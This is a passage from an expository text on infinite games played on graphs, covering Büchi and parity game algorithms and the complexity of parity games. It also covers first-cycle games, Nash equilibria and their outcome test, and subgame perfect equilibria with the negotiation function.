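Winning regions can also overlap. In the earlier variant where Bob wins at both s and t, his region includes b because he can move from there to t, and it includes a because both of Ann's edges lead to s or b. Bob's region is now all four vertices, while Ann's is still {t}.

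### Büchi games by repeated attractors

A player who can force one visit to F may be unable to force a second. Suppose Ann wants to visit p infinitely often in the five-vertex graph. Her attractor of {p} is {p, r}, so she can force one visit from either vertex. But from p she has to move to q or h. At h the token is stuck, and at q Bob can move it to g, where it is also stuck.

The algorithm for Büchi games removes such vertices round by round:

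1. Compute Ann's attractor of F. From every vertex outside it, the opponents can avoid F forever, so they win there.
2. Compute the opponents' attractor of those losing vertices. They win from all of it, since they can first drive the token to a vertex where they win. Remove it from the graph.
3. Repeat on what remains, until a round removes nothing.

In the example, the vertices outside Ann's attractor are q, g and h. The opponents' attractor of these vertices adds p, because both of Ann's edges from p lead to them, and then r, because both of its edges lead to g or p. No vertices remain, so Ann cannot force a win from any vertex.

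If F is {p, g} instead, the first round removes only h and the next round removes nothing. Ann then wins from the other four vertices. In general, she wins from every vertex that remains at the end. She can force a visit to F from each of them, and the opponents cannot leave the remaining graph, so after each visit she can force another. Every round except the last removes at least one vertex, so there are at most |V| + 1 rounds.

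### Parity games and positional strategies

Parity games need the same two operations, taking attractors and removing vertices, but nested inside one another. The method goes back to Robert McNaughton and Wiesław Zielonka. It also proves that both sides have positional winning strategies. Suppose Ann wants the largest recurring colour to be even, and the largest colour d in the graph is even. (If d is odd, the two sides swap roles.)

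Let A be Ann's attractor of the vertices with colour d. Remove A and solve the remaining game, which has fewer colours. There are two cases.

If Ann wins from every vertex of the smaller game, she wins from every vertex of the full game. She plays her winning strategy for the smaller game while the token is outside A, and moves it towards colour d whenever it is inside. If the token visits A infinitely often, d recurs infinitely often and she wins. Otherwise the token eventually stays outside A, and her strategy for the smaller game wins. Both strategies are positional, so the combined strategy is too.

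If the opponents win from some set W of the smaller game, they also win from W in the full game, because Ann cannot move into A from outside it. They therefore win from their whole attractor of W. Removing that attractor leaves a game with fewer vertices, which can then be solved.

We can apply this to the passing game with the colours a = 1, b = 2, s = 3 and t = 4. Ann's attractor of t is {t}. In the remaining graph, Bob wins from s, whose loop has colour 3, and Ann wins from a and b, where the token goes back and forth and the largest colour is 2. Bob's attractor of {s} is just {s}, since Ann can avoid s from a. Once s is removed, Ann wins from every remaining vertex, so her region is {a, b, t}, and her strategy is always to pass. With the reachability goal, her region was only {t}.

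Not every omega-regular objective allows positional strategies. If Ann owns a vertex with edges to x and y and must visit both infinitely often, a strategy that always makes the same choice there fails. She needs to remember which one she visited last.

### How fast can an algorithm solve parity games?

Any omega-regular game can be converted into a parity game, which is why *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) calls parity objectives a canonical representation. A fast algorithm for parity games also gives a fast way to check whether a system satisfies a formula of the modal μ-calculus, a central problem in program verification.

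Positional strategies make answers easy to check. Ann's positional strategy proves that she wins from v if, after deleting the edges from her vertices that it doesn't use, no cycle reachable from v has an odd largest colour. Her opponents' positional strategy proves the opposite answer in the same way. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP. If it were NP-complete, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked in 1991 whether a polynomial algorithm exists.

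The recursive method above takes n^(O(d)) steps in the worst case, for n vertices and d colours, which is exponential if d grows with n. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017), reduced the exponent to the order of log n. For n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, which is still huge but far smaller than 2^n = 2^1024.

Their method keeps a short record as the token moves, tracking chains of moments in the play such that the largest colour between any two of them is even. A chain of more than n moments must contain the same vertex twice, so the token has gone round a loop whose largest colour is even, which is good for Ann. Instead of storing whole chains, the record keeps at most one colour for each chain length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it has about log n entries. Pairing records with vertices turns the parity game into a reachability game on a graph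 of quasi-polynomial size, which can be solved by computing an attractor.

In November 2025 van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, presented an algorithm that takes on the order of n²(n + m) steps, where m is the number of edges. The algorithm is wrong, as a game with five vertices shows. Ann owns e, from which the token can go to d or f. From f it goes back to e. From d it goes to y, and then alternates between y and z forever. The colours are d = 4, e = 3, f = 2 and y = z = 1. (The paper lets the smallest colour decide, so the order is reversed here.)

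Ann loses from every vertex. If she always moves from e to f, the largest recurring colour is 3, and if she ever moves to d, only colour 1 recurs. The algorithm, however, goes through these steps:

1. It starts from the vertices with even colours, d and f, and computes Ann's attractor of them, {d, e, f}.
2. It checks whether the odd colour at e is dangerous. Ann can move from e to d, which has a larger even colour, so it treats e as harmless.
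3. It discards d, because d leads out of the attractor to y.
4. It does not check e again, although the reason for treating e as harmless has gone. It ends with {e, f} and assigns both vertices to Ann.

The paper's theorem that Ann wins from every region found this way is therefore false. Repeating the check after each removal gives the right answer for this game, but the paper does not prove that this works in general.

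So the October 2026 papers that still cited quasi-polynomial time for parity games were right to do so. One of them, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), also extended the bound to games in which some moves are random. OpenAI published quasi-polynomial algorithms for several related games that month.

The bound was superseded in November 2026 through mean-payoff games, in which Ann tries to maximize the mean payoff and her opponents try to minimize it. Marcin Jurdziński showed in 1998 how to translate parity games into mean-payoff games. In a game with n vertices, every edge leaving a vertex of colour c gets the weight (−n)^c, and Ann wins the parity game exactly when she can guarantee a mean payoff above 0.

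In the coloured passing game, n is 4 and the weights for colours 1 to 4 are −4, 16, −64 and 256. Passing forever gives an average weight of (−4 + 16)/2 = 6, so Ann wins, while staying at s gives an average of −64.

The translation works because both sides have positional optimal strategies in mean-payoff games, so the play ends in a loop that visits each of its vertices once per round. If the largest colour on the loop is c, a vertex of that colour contributes a weight of size n^c. The other vertices, of which there are at most n − 1, can together contribute at most (n − 1)·n^(c−1) in the opposite direction. This is less than n^c, so the sign of the total depends only on whether c is even.

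Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) solve stochastic mean-payoff games in polynomial time when the number of random vertices is fixed (*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*). This includes mean-payoff games with no random vertices. Jurdziński's translation turns parity games into such games, with weights that have only polynomially many digits, so parity games are in P.

Their algorithm first works with discounted payoffs. It keeps a strategy for Ann that guarantees her some value and a strategy for her opponents that limits her to some value. Each round improves both strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the two values. Lu and colleagues show that the possible gaps fall into polynomially many size ranges, so polynomially many rounds close the gap. They then choose a discount factor so close to 1 that the resulting strategies are also optimal for the long-run average.

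In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) lists a more general result among that month's advances, a polynomial-time algorithm for two-sided games with perfect information and random moves. Soleymani and Farina's chain of reductions shows that parity games also translate into these games.

Lu and colleagues also use a construction from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, published on 24 November. "Strongly polynomial" means the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the size of the numbers. Researchers had already reduced parity games to linear programs, as *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) recounts. But the reduction produces numbers too long to write out in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for linear programs did not settle the question by itself.

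The new bound is theoretical, and the recursive method is still among the fastest in practice despite its exponential worst case. The bound also does not make every omega-regular game easy, since Muller games whose winning sets are lists of colours remain PSPACE-hard.

### Stopping at the first cycle

A positional strategy makes the same choice every time the token returns to a vertex, so we might hope to stop the game at the first repeated vertex. Benjamin Aminof and Sasha Rubin introduced first-cycle games, which use this rule. A play then has at most |V| moves and forms a lasso, with the token going around the loop only once. Żyndul (2026) compares deciding the winner based on the loop alone with deciding it based on the whole lasso.

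A parity game has the same winner if play stops at the first loop and only that loop is judged. Suppose Ann wins the infinite game from v with a positional strategy. Then every loop the token can form while she follows it has an even largest colour, since otherwise her opponents could repeat a loop with an odd largest colour forever. So she also wins if the first loop decides the game. The same reasoning applies to her opponents at the vertices where they win, and by determinacy one side or the other wins from each vertex. The same argument works for mean-payoff games.

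If the whole lasso determines the winner, not just its cycle, the parity condition becomes weak parity, where the largest colour that occurs anywhere in the play decides. The server from earlier gets colour 2 when it answers a request and 3 when it crashes. If it crashes once and then answers requests forever, it wins the infinite parity game but loses under weak parity. Weak parity games still have positional winning strategies, and computing attractors to the largest colours solves them in polynomial time.

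For reachability, by contrast, judging the whole lasso preserves the winner, because a player following an attractor strategy reaches the target before any vertex repeats. Judging only the loop can change the winner, because the token may pass through the target before entering a loop that does not contain it.

Mean-payoff games become much harder when the average covers the whole lasso. Żyndul proves that deciding whether Ann can secure an average of at least 0 is then PSPACE-complete. The proof encodes a logical formula. The two sides take turns setting its variables to true or false by choosing which of two vertices the token visits. The opponent then picks a clause, and Ann picks one of its literals, which sends the token back to the matching vertex. If the token has been there before, the play ends with a total of 0 and Ann wins. Otherwise the token takes one more edge, of weight −1,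 and Ann loses.

The right move in this game can depend on which vertices the token has already visited, so a positional strategy is no longer enough. A memory with 2^|V| states always suffices, and Żyndul gives games in which Ann needs exponentially many states.

| Objective | Part of the play that counts | Same winner as the infinite game? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | whole lasso | yes | polynomial |
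| Parity | loop | yes | polynomial |
| Parity | whole lasso | no, it becomes weak parity | polynomial |
| Mean payoff at least 0 | loop | yes | polynomial |
| Mean payoff at least 0 | whole lasso | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Length divisible by a fixed k ≥ 2 | loop or whole lasso | no infinite version | PSPACE-complete |

The games in the last row end within |V| moves, but they can still be hard because there can be exponentially many ways to play them and the winner depends on a count that cannot be determined from the current vertex alone.

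## Nash equilibrium: when no player can turn a loss into a win alone

From vertex a in the passing game, neither Ann nor Bob can force a win, and each can make sure the other loses. The winning regions therefore don't determine what the two of them will do there. Game theorists usually look for strategy profiles that the players would stick to once they had adopted them, given that each player controls only their own strategy.

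Given a strategy profile σ and a starting vertex v₀, player i can switch from σᵢ to another strategy τ while the other players keep theirs, which gives the profile (σ₋ᵢ, τ). The switch is a profitable deviation if it raises player i's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player has a profitable deviation. Bruyère compares it to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others keep it.

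With payoffs of 0 and 1, a player can gain only by moving from 0 to 1, so a player who already wins never has a profitable deviation. The profile σ is therefore a Nash equilibrium from v₀ exactly when each player who loses in the outcome of σ would still lose after switching to any other strategy while the others keep theirs.

The passing game has four positional profiles.

| Ann at a | Bob at b | Outcome from a | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Nash equilibrium? |
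|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | (ab)^ω | (0, 0) | yes |
| pass | move to t | ab t^ω | (1, 0) | yes |
| move to s | pass | a s^ω | (0, 1) | yes |
| move to s | move to t | a s^ω | (0, 1) | no, Ann could pass and win |

If both always pass, neither can win alone, because Ann needs Bob to move to t and Bob needs Ann to move to s. The last two profiles have the same outcome and differ only in what Bob would do at b, which the token never reaches. Ann gains by passing only if Bob would move to t. So the play alone doesn't determine whether a profile is an equilibrium. An equilibrium outcome is a play that at least one Nash equilibrium produces, and a s^ω is one because of the third profile.

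### A test for equilibrium outcomes

For prefix-independent objectives, we can test whether a play is an equilibrium outcome using only the play and the winning regions, without listing the infinitely many profiles. Let Wᵢ be the winning region of player i, and assume that the objectives are Borel, so that the two-sided games are determined.

A play ρ is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it never visits the winning region of any player who loses it.

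Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, gives a proof, which has two halves.

Suppose first that σ has outcome ρ, that player i loses ρ, and that ρ visits some vertex v in Wᵢ. Player i can follow σᵢ until the token reaches v and then switch to a winning strategy for v, as though the game had just started there. The token still reaches v because the other players keep following σ. From v on, player i wins whatever the others do, and since the objective is prefix-independent, player i wins the whole play. This deviation is profitable, so σ is not an equilibrium.

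For the converse, suppose that ρ avoids the winning regions of all its losers. We have to find strategies that produce ρ and give no loser a way to win. The players agree on two rules:

- As long as the history is a beginning of ρ, the owner of the current vertex makes the next move of ρ.
- If player i is the first to leave ρ, all the others unite against player i for the rest of the game. They use a joint strategy that defeats player i from the vertex to which player i has just moved, if there is one.

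If everyone follows these rules, the outcome is ρ. Now let player i be a loser who leaves ρ at a vertex v by moving to w. Since ρ avoids Wᵢ, v is not in Wᵢ, so w is not in Wᵢ either. Otherwise player i could have won from v by moving to w. By determinacy, the others have a joint strategy that defeats player i from w, and they use it. Player i loses the rest of the play and so, by prefix-independence, all of it. No loser has a profitable deviation, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium with outcome ρ.

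Such strategies are called punishment, threat or trigger strategies. They come from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players play the same game over and over, and they underlie the "folk theorems" about which payoffs are stable in those games.

When a player leaves the agreed play, the others need to know whom to punish. Goeminne, in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Games Played on Graphs*, uses a function that assigns to each history the first player who left the agreed play, or nobody if no one has. Every vertex has one owner and everyone sees the moves, so the players can tell who left first. The function's value then stays the same for the rest of the play, so a player who leaves and then steers the token back to the agreed vertices still faces punishment.

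To check a play, we need to look only at the vertices that each loser owns. If the token is in Wᵢ at a vertex that belongs to someone else, every edge from there leads to another vertex of Wᵢ, because a winning strategy has to work against any move by the others. The token can therefore leave Wᵢ only through a move by player i. If the play entered Wᵢ but never reached a vertex there that player i owns, the token would stay in Wᵢ and player i would win. So if player i loses a play that visits Wᵢ, the play must visit a vertex of Wᵢ that player i owns.

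A simplified version of one of Goeminne's examples shows how the test rules out plays. Bob owns u and can move the token from there to c or e. Ann owns c and d. She must move the token from c to d, and from d she can move it back to c or on to f. Once the token reaches e or f, it stays there forever. Ann wins if the token visits c infinitely often, and Bob wins if it ends at e or f. Ann's winning region is {c, d}, since she can keep the token moving between them. Bob's is {u, e, f}, since he can move from u to e.

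| Play from u | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Does it visit the loser's region? | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u e^ω | (0, 1) | no | yes |
| u (cd)^ω | (1, 0) | yes, Bob's at u | no |
| u (cd)^k f^ω, with k ≥ 1 | (0, 1) | yes, Ann's at c | no |

Only one play from u is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Bob wins the plays that end at f only because Ann gives up a win she could have secured.

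If two players have exactly opposite objectives, the equilibrium condition reduces to the theory of winning strategies. By determinacy, one player has a winning strategy from the starting vertex. That player wins in every equilibrium, since they could otherwise switch to that strategy and win. Controller design with a hostile environment is an example of this special case.

Ummels shows that if a randomised equilibrium makes some players win with probability 1 and all the others with probability 0, then an equilibrium without randomisation has the same winners and losers. Randomisation also allows equilibria in which a player wins with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible without it. Suppose Ann owns a vertex with edges to two final vertices, and she wins at both while Bob wins at only one. She is indifferent, so she can mix the two moves in any proportion, and Bob's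 probability of winning in equilibrium can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Reachability and safety

Reachability is not prefix-independent, but the same test works for it. If a play visits a loser's region, that player can switch to the attractor strategy there and reach the target, and a visit to the target wins regardless of what happened earlier. If a play avoids the region, it also avoids the target, which is part of the region. If the loser leaves the agreed play, the others can keep the token away from the target from then on, so the loser never reaches it.

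The test must not reject a play because of a player who wins it, though. Suppose Ann's target in the passing game is b instead of t, so that her region is {a, b}. In the play aba s^ω, the token visits b, returns to a and then moves to s. Ann has won once the token reaches b, but the part of the play from the second visit to a starts in her region and misses her target. Judged alone, that part would look like a mistake. Goeminne's general version of the test also covers numerical payoffs and compares, at each vertex, what the owner gets from there on with what the owner could guarantee from there. For reachability, she therefore stops checking a player as soon as the token has visited that player's target.

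A player with a safety objective loses for good when the play first enters the player's forbidden set. So with safety objectives, a play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when, for each loser, it does not visit the loser's winning region before it first enters the loser's forbidden set.

The test can give the wrong result if we apply it to the whole play. Suppose that Ann wants the token never to visit b, and that it starts at b. She has already lost, so no deviation can help her. Her winning region is {a, s, t}, because she can move from a to s and avoid b. Every play from b goes next to a or t, which are both in that region, so the test would reject every play from b.

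Both rules follow from a larger game in which each vertex also records which players' targets or forbidden sets the token has already visited. On that graph, reachability and safety are prefix-independent, so the original test applies. Once the token has entered a player's forbidden set, that player has no winning strategy from then on, so later vertices cannot make the play fail the test for that player. With n players, the larger graph can have 2ⁿ copies of every vertex, and the direct rules avoid building it. For other omega-regular objectives, we can pair the vertices with the states of parity automata, as before, and apply the test to the resulting graph.

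### Why an equilibrium always exists

The test reduces the existence of an equilibrium to whether there is a play whose losers could never have forced a win. When the objectives are prefix-independent, the following rule produces such a play. Each player i moves arbitrarily until the token first enters Wᵢ. If it enters at a vertex v, player i from then on follows a winning strategy for v.

The token may be in several winning regions at once, but the rules cannot conflict, because each player's strategy applies only to that player's own vertices. Let ρ be the resulting play. If ρ enters player i's winning region Wᵢ, player i wins the rest of the play, since a winning strategy works whatever the others do, and therefore wins ρ by prefix-independence. So ρ never enters the winning region of a player who loses it, and by the test, ρ is an equilibrium outcome.

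The rule gives the outcome but not the full equilibrium. In the passing game, neither region contains a or b, so the rule allows Ann to move to s immediately and Bob to plan a move to t. The play a s^ω meets the test, but Ann could do better by passing, because Bob would then move to t. The equilibrium also needs a punishment, in which Bob always passes back if Ann does not move to s.

*On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski, 2004) presented the existence theorem for omega-regular objectives, including for games in which chance makes some of the moves. *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2010) identifies an inaccuracy in the proof, which took any optimal strategies for the players, added threats, and concluded that the result was an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

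Ummels's counterexample has two decisions. Ann starts at m, where she can end the game with a loss for both players or move to n. At n, Bob chooses between an ending in which only Ann wins and one in which both win. Bob cannot force a win from m, because Ann can end the game at once, so all his strategies are optimal from m, even one that picks the ending where he loses. Ann's optimal strategy is to move to n, and together these strategies give (1, 0). But no equilibrium has these payoffs, because n is in Bob's winning region and he would switch. The rule above avoids the problem by making each player play a winning strategy from the first vertex where they have one, and Ummels's corrected proof also relies on strategies of this kind.

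The theorem also holds without prefix-independence, which only makes the proof shorter. In general, whether a player can still force a win depends on the whole history, so we define player i's region as a set of histories instead of vertices. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Ummels states the theorem for all Borel objectives, even on infinite graphs.

Determinacy is the only deep fact the proof uses. Le Roux and Pauly (2016) generalized this in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*. Under fairly broad conditions, if one of the players has a finite-memory winning strategy in each two-player win/lose game of some class, then the corresponding games with many players and many possible outcomes have Nash equilibria in finite-memory strategies. They trace the idea of deriving equilibria from determinacy to Thuijsman and Raghavan and to Grädel and Ummels.

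The existence of an equilibrium does not determine who wins. Suppose Ann owns x, where she can leave the token or move it to y. Bob owns y, where he can send it back to x or on to w, and both players win if it reaches w. Ann's winning region is {w} and Bob's is {y, w}. If the token stays at x forever, both lose, and the play visits neither region, so it is an equilibrium outcome. In this equilibrium, Bob sends the token back whenever Ann moves it to y, although he would win by moving it to w. The play xy w^ω, in which both win, is also an equilibrium outcome. Ummels points out that the 2004 algorithm can return an equilibrium in which everybody loses even when everybody wins in another, which is why later work looks for equilibria with chosen winners.

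### Every play of the passing game passes

In the passing game from a, Ann's winning region is {t} and Bob's is {s}. The test gives these results:

- In (ab)^ω both players lose, and the token visits neither t nor s.
- In the plays that end at s, only Ann loses, and the token never visits t.
- In the plays that end at t, only Bob loses, and the token never visits s.

So every play from a is an equilibrium outcome. In the equilibrium where Ann moves to s after k round trips, Bob always passes back. Ann loses, with payoff 0, whether she moves to s or passes forever, so she has no profitable deviation. In the equilibrium where Bob moves to t after k round trips, Ann always passes.

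Each of the three possible payoff pairs in this game, including the one where both players lose, therefore occurs in some Nash equilibrium.

The definition also doesn't explain how the players come to hold matching strategies, as Ummels notes about Nash equilibria in general. In one equilibrium Ann moves to s and Bob passes, and in another Bob moves to t and Ann passes. If Ann plays her strategy from the first and Bob plays his from the second, the result is the fourth profile in the table, which is not an equilibrium.

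### The case against assuming a hostile environment

The case for using equilibria in controller design starts from the solutions that the assumption of a hostile environment can hide. In the version that Brihaye and colleagues give, with the steps spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A strategy that wins against a hostile environment wins against every environment, whatever its goal.
2. If no such strategy exists, then by determinacy the environment has some way of behaving that defeats every strategy of the system.
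3. The environment usually has a goal of its own, and behaving in that way may make it miss this goal.
4. An environment that pursues its own goal will not choose to lose when it could win.
5. So a system may be able to meet its specification in its real environment even when the hostile analysis reports that no solution exists.

The first two steps are mathematical results. They show that the traditional method never approves a bad controller, and that an answer of "no solution" means only that some behaviour would defeat the system, not that anybody has a reason to behave that way. The third step is a claim about the systems that engineers build, and it is hard to dispute for systems made of many parts. Bruyère calls the fully antagonistic environment "a bold abstraction of reality". The fourth step, that the environment acts rationally, is an assumption.

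The variant of the passing game in which Bob wins at both s and t illustrates the whole argument. Ann is the system and wants to reach t. A hostile Bob could stop her by passing back forever, but then he would lose too. His winning region contains all four vertices, so by the test he wins in every equilibrium, and endless passing is no longer an equilibrium outcome. If Ann commits to always passing, the token never reaches s, so Bob can win only by moving to t, where Ann wins too.

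Finding one equilibrium in which the system wins is weaker than this, since there may be others in which it loses. The same variant has equilibria that end at s, where Ann loses. Bruyère's survey distinguishes two design problems in which the system fixes its strategy and the other players then settle on an equilibrium among themselves. In the cooperative problem, the system needs a strategy for which at least one of these equilibria meets its specification, and the other players agree to play that equilibrium. In the adversarial problem, every one of these equilibria must meet the specification.

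| Bob wins at | Hostile Bob: can Ann be sure of t? | Cooperative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| s or t | no | yes | yes, if she always passes |
| s only | no | yes | no |

In the original game, where Bob wins only at s, he may cooperate with Ann, but she cannot count on it. If she always passes, he loses whatever he does, so moving to t and passing back are equally good for him. If she plans to move to s, he will wait for her to do so. The adversarial problem is closer to the old guarantee because it doesn't rely on the other players' goodwill. Brice studies the corresponding problem of rational verification, which is to check whether a given strategy meets the specification against all rational responses.

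### What the argument takes for granted

Even the adversarial version depends on knowing the other players' goals. Ann's plan of always passing works in the variant because Bob also wins at t. The next table shows how the same plan does if her designers are wrong about Bob's goal.

| What Bob actually wants | His rational responses to "always pass" | Result for Ann |
|---|---|---|
| To reach s or t | Move to t sooner or later | She wins |
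| To reach s | Anything, since he loses in any case | She may win or lose |
| To keep the token away from t | Pass back forever | She loses |

The graph and Ann's strategy are the same in all three rows. A designer who works from the wrong row can prove a controller correct and still see it fail. The hostile analysis avoids this mistake because it uses no information about the other players' goals, but it may reject a controller that would have worked. Which mistake matters more depends on the application. It seems reasonable to attribute goals to the companies that run power stations on a shared grid, and perhaps to infer those goals from their contracts. The rain that fills a reservoir has no goals, so the designer has to allow for every possible behaviour.

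Knowing the other players' goals is not enough if they fail to act on them. A component with a well-documented specification may have a bug that makes it violate that specification and pass the token back forever. An equilibrium guarantees that no player gains by leaving the agreed play, but it does not protect the others if someone leaves it anyway. In the variant, if Bob passes back by mistake, both he and Ann lose.

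A Nash equilibrium also rules out only changes of strategy by one player alone. In the game with x, y and w, the profile in which Ann leaves the token at x and Bob would send it back from y is an equilibrium, but both would win if they changed their strategies together. Players who can talk to each other might well agree to make such a change.

The punishments raise a further doubt, since that profile is an equilibrium only because Bob would give up his own win at y to stop Ann from reaching w. The definition permits this because it compares the agreed play only with plays from v₀ that result when a single player changes strategy. The other players' response must deter that player, but it need not be good for them. *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games* questions for this kind of reason whether Nash equilibrium is a satisfactory notion of rational behaviour in games that go on forever.

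## Credible threats and ties: subgame perfect and secure equilibria

A Nash equilibrium may depend on a punishment that would make the punishers lose when they could have won. Brice gives an example in which Ann and Bob are asked in turn to sign a document. Ann chooses first, and Bob is asked only if she signs. Both win if both sign, and otherwise both lose.

On a graph, the token starts at v₁, which Ann owns. If she signs, it moves to Bob's vertex v₂, and if she refuses, it moves to a final vertex, "no". If Bob then signs, the token moves to another final vertex, "yes", and if he refuses, it moves to "no". Both players want the token to reach "yes". The token never leaves a final vertex, so reaching "yes" is the same as visiting it infinitely often, and we can treat the objectives as prefix-independent.

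This game has two Nash equilibria. In one, both players sign. In the other, both plan to refuse. Ann cannot gain by signing, because Bob would then refuse, and Bob cannot gain by changing his plan, because the token never reaches him. Yet if Ann did sign, Bob would win by signing and lose by refusing. Game theorists call his plan to refuse a non-credible threat, even if he doesn't intend it as a threat.

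Brice gives a second example, a car park whose entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. The drivers adopt sensible rules of priority and add that if anyone jumps the queue, all the others will stop for good. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who jumps the queue ends up stuck too. But the other drivers also want to get home, so nobody should expect them to carry out the threat.

### Equilibrium after every history

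Reinhard Selten's 1965 remedy requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, not only at the start.

Let hv be a history that ends at the vertex v. The subgame after hv is the game that starts at v, where each player's payoff for a play π is their payoff for the whole play hπ in the original game. A strategy σᵢ carries over to the subgame by making the move σᵢ(hh′) after each history h′ there. A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, for every history hv from the starting vertex, the strategies carried over form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame after hv. This includes histories that never occur when all players follow the profile.

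In the signing game, the profile in which both players refuse is not subgame perfect, because after the history v₁v₂ Bob loses by refusing and could win by signing. Both players sign in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

The definition also rules out the earlier equilibrium in which Ann leaves the token at x because Bob would send it back from y, although both would win if he moved it to w. After any history that ends at y, Bob can win, so he must win in the equilibrium of that subgame. He wins only at w, where Ann wins too, so she can win by moving to y.

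Subgame perfection rules out only those threats that would require the punisher to give up a win. A player who loses in any case can still punish others. In the passing game, for example, every play from a is still the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose Ann moves to s once she has passed k times, and Bob always passes back. After any history, Bob wins if he has not already lost, and Ann can't win unless she has already won, because Bob never moves to t. So neither can gain by deviating. The same argument with the roles reversed covers the plays that end at t. If both always pass, neither can gain by deviating alone after any history.

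Subgame perfection is also desirable for engineering reasons. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2012) point out in *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* that a controller may have to take over a system without knowing what has happened so far. A strategy that makes sense only from the initial position would not be robust enough.

### Why one always exists with payoffs 0 and 1

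Brihaye and colleagues recall that every Boolean game with omega-regular objectives has a subgame perfect equilibrium. We can prove this for parity objectives by deleting edges, then extend it to the other omega-regular objectives by translating those games into parity games on a larger graph.

1. For each player, find the winning region in the current graph and a positional strategy that wins from all of it.
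2. At each vertex from which the owner can force a win, keep only the edge that this strategy uses.
3. Repeat until no more edges disappear.

Deleting edges never shrinks a player's winning region, because that player keeps a winning strategy there and the others only lose options. When the process stops, the player has no bad moves left in the region, so any play in the reduced graph that enters it is a win for that player.

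The equilibrium uses only edges of the reduced graph. If a player deviates from the plan, the others switch to a positional joint strategy, also within the reduced graph, that defeats this player from every vertex outside the player's region. If a different player then deviates from the new plan, the others switch to a strategy against that player instead.

After any history, the strategies produce a play. A player who loses this play never enters their own region, so all the edges at their vertices on it are still in the graph. Any deviation leads to another vertex outside their region, from which the others defeat them. The others don't have to give up a win to do this, because in the reduced graph a player with a forced win can no longer miss it.

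In the signing game, Bob can force a win from v₂, so the first round deletes his edge to "no". Ann can now force a win from v₁, so the second round deletes her edge to "no", which leaves only signing.

The theorem depends on there being only two payoffs. Bruyère and colleagues give a game on the same graph as the passing game in which both players rank three outcomes and no subgame perfect equilibrium exists. Ann likes t best, then s, and endless passing least. Bob likes endless passing best, then t, and s least.

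Suppose a subgame perfect equilibrium exists. Then the players cannot pass forever after any history, because Ann would rather move to s. So if the players kept passing, there would be infinitely many turns at which one of them planned to stop.

If Ann planned to move to s at infinitely many of these turns, Bob would have to plan to move to t just before each of them, since he prefers t to s. But then Ann would do better to keep passing until Bob moved to t, which she likes best. So from some point on, Ann never plans to move to s. Bob can then get what he likes best by passing forever, so he should not plan to move to t either. This contradicts the assumption that somebody always plans to stop.

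### The negotiation function

A play is a Nash equilibrium outcome if no loser could have forced a win against all the others. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, a player faces only opponents who will not give up their own wins, but what those opponents can win depends on what everyone else will do.

Léonard Brice, Jean-François Raskin and Marie van den Bogaard broke this circle with the negotiation function, introduced in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (2021). According to Brice's *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026), two groups had already used the same idea without treating it as a function. János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski used it in an iterative description of subgame perfect equilibria published in 2017, and another group used it in a 2019 algorithm for games in which players want to reach their targets quickly.

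The function works on labellings called requirements. A requirement λ labels each vertex with the smallest payoff its owner will accept once the token is there. A play is λ-consistent if, for every vertex it visits, the owner's payoff from that visit onwards is at least the vertex's label. With labels 0 and 1, a player who owns a visited vertex labelled 1 must win.

A requirement also limits how the others may punish a player i. Their joint strategy is λ-rational if, after every history that it allows, it still allows at least one λ-consistent play. The punishers can therefore all hope to get what they demand, provided that player i eventually plays along. The negotiation function turns λ into a new requirement. For a vertex v of player i,

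nego(λ)(v) = inf over λ-rational joint strategies of the others, sup over strategies of player i, of player i's payoff from v.

In a Boolean game, the new label is 1 if player i has a winning reply to every λ-rational joint strategy, and 0 otherwise. Labels never go down. The process starts with every label at 0 and applies the function until no label changes.

| Labelling | v₁ (Ann) | v₂ (Bob) | "yes" | "no" | Consistent plays from v₁ |
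|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three |
| λ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ann refuses; both sign |
| λ₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | both sign |

In the first round, nobody demands anything, so Bob may refuse and Ann can't be sure of more than 0 at v₁. Bob can secure 1 at v₂ by signing. In the second round, a plan in which Bob refuses at v₂ is no longer λ₁-rational, because he would get 0 at a vertex where he demands 1. Ann can now count on him to sign, so her label rises to 1. The labels don't change in a third round.

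We can also compute a label through a game between two new players, Prover and Challenger. Prover tries to keep Ann's payoff low, and Challenger makes Ann's decisions. To find λ₂(v₁), Prover first proposes a λ₁-consistent play from v₁, the one in which Ann refuses. Challenger may accept it or have Ann sign instead. If Ann signs, Prover must propose a λ₁-consistent play from v₂, and Bob signs in the only such play. So Challenger can obtain 1 for Ann. With λ₀ in place of λ₁, Prover could have proposed that Bob refuse.

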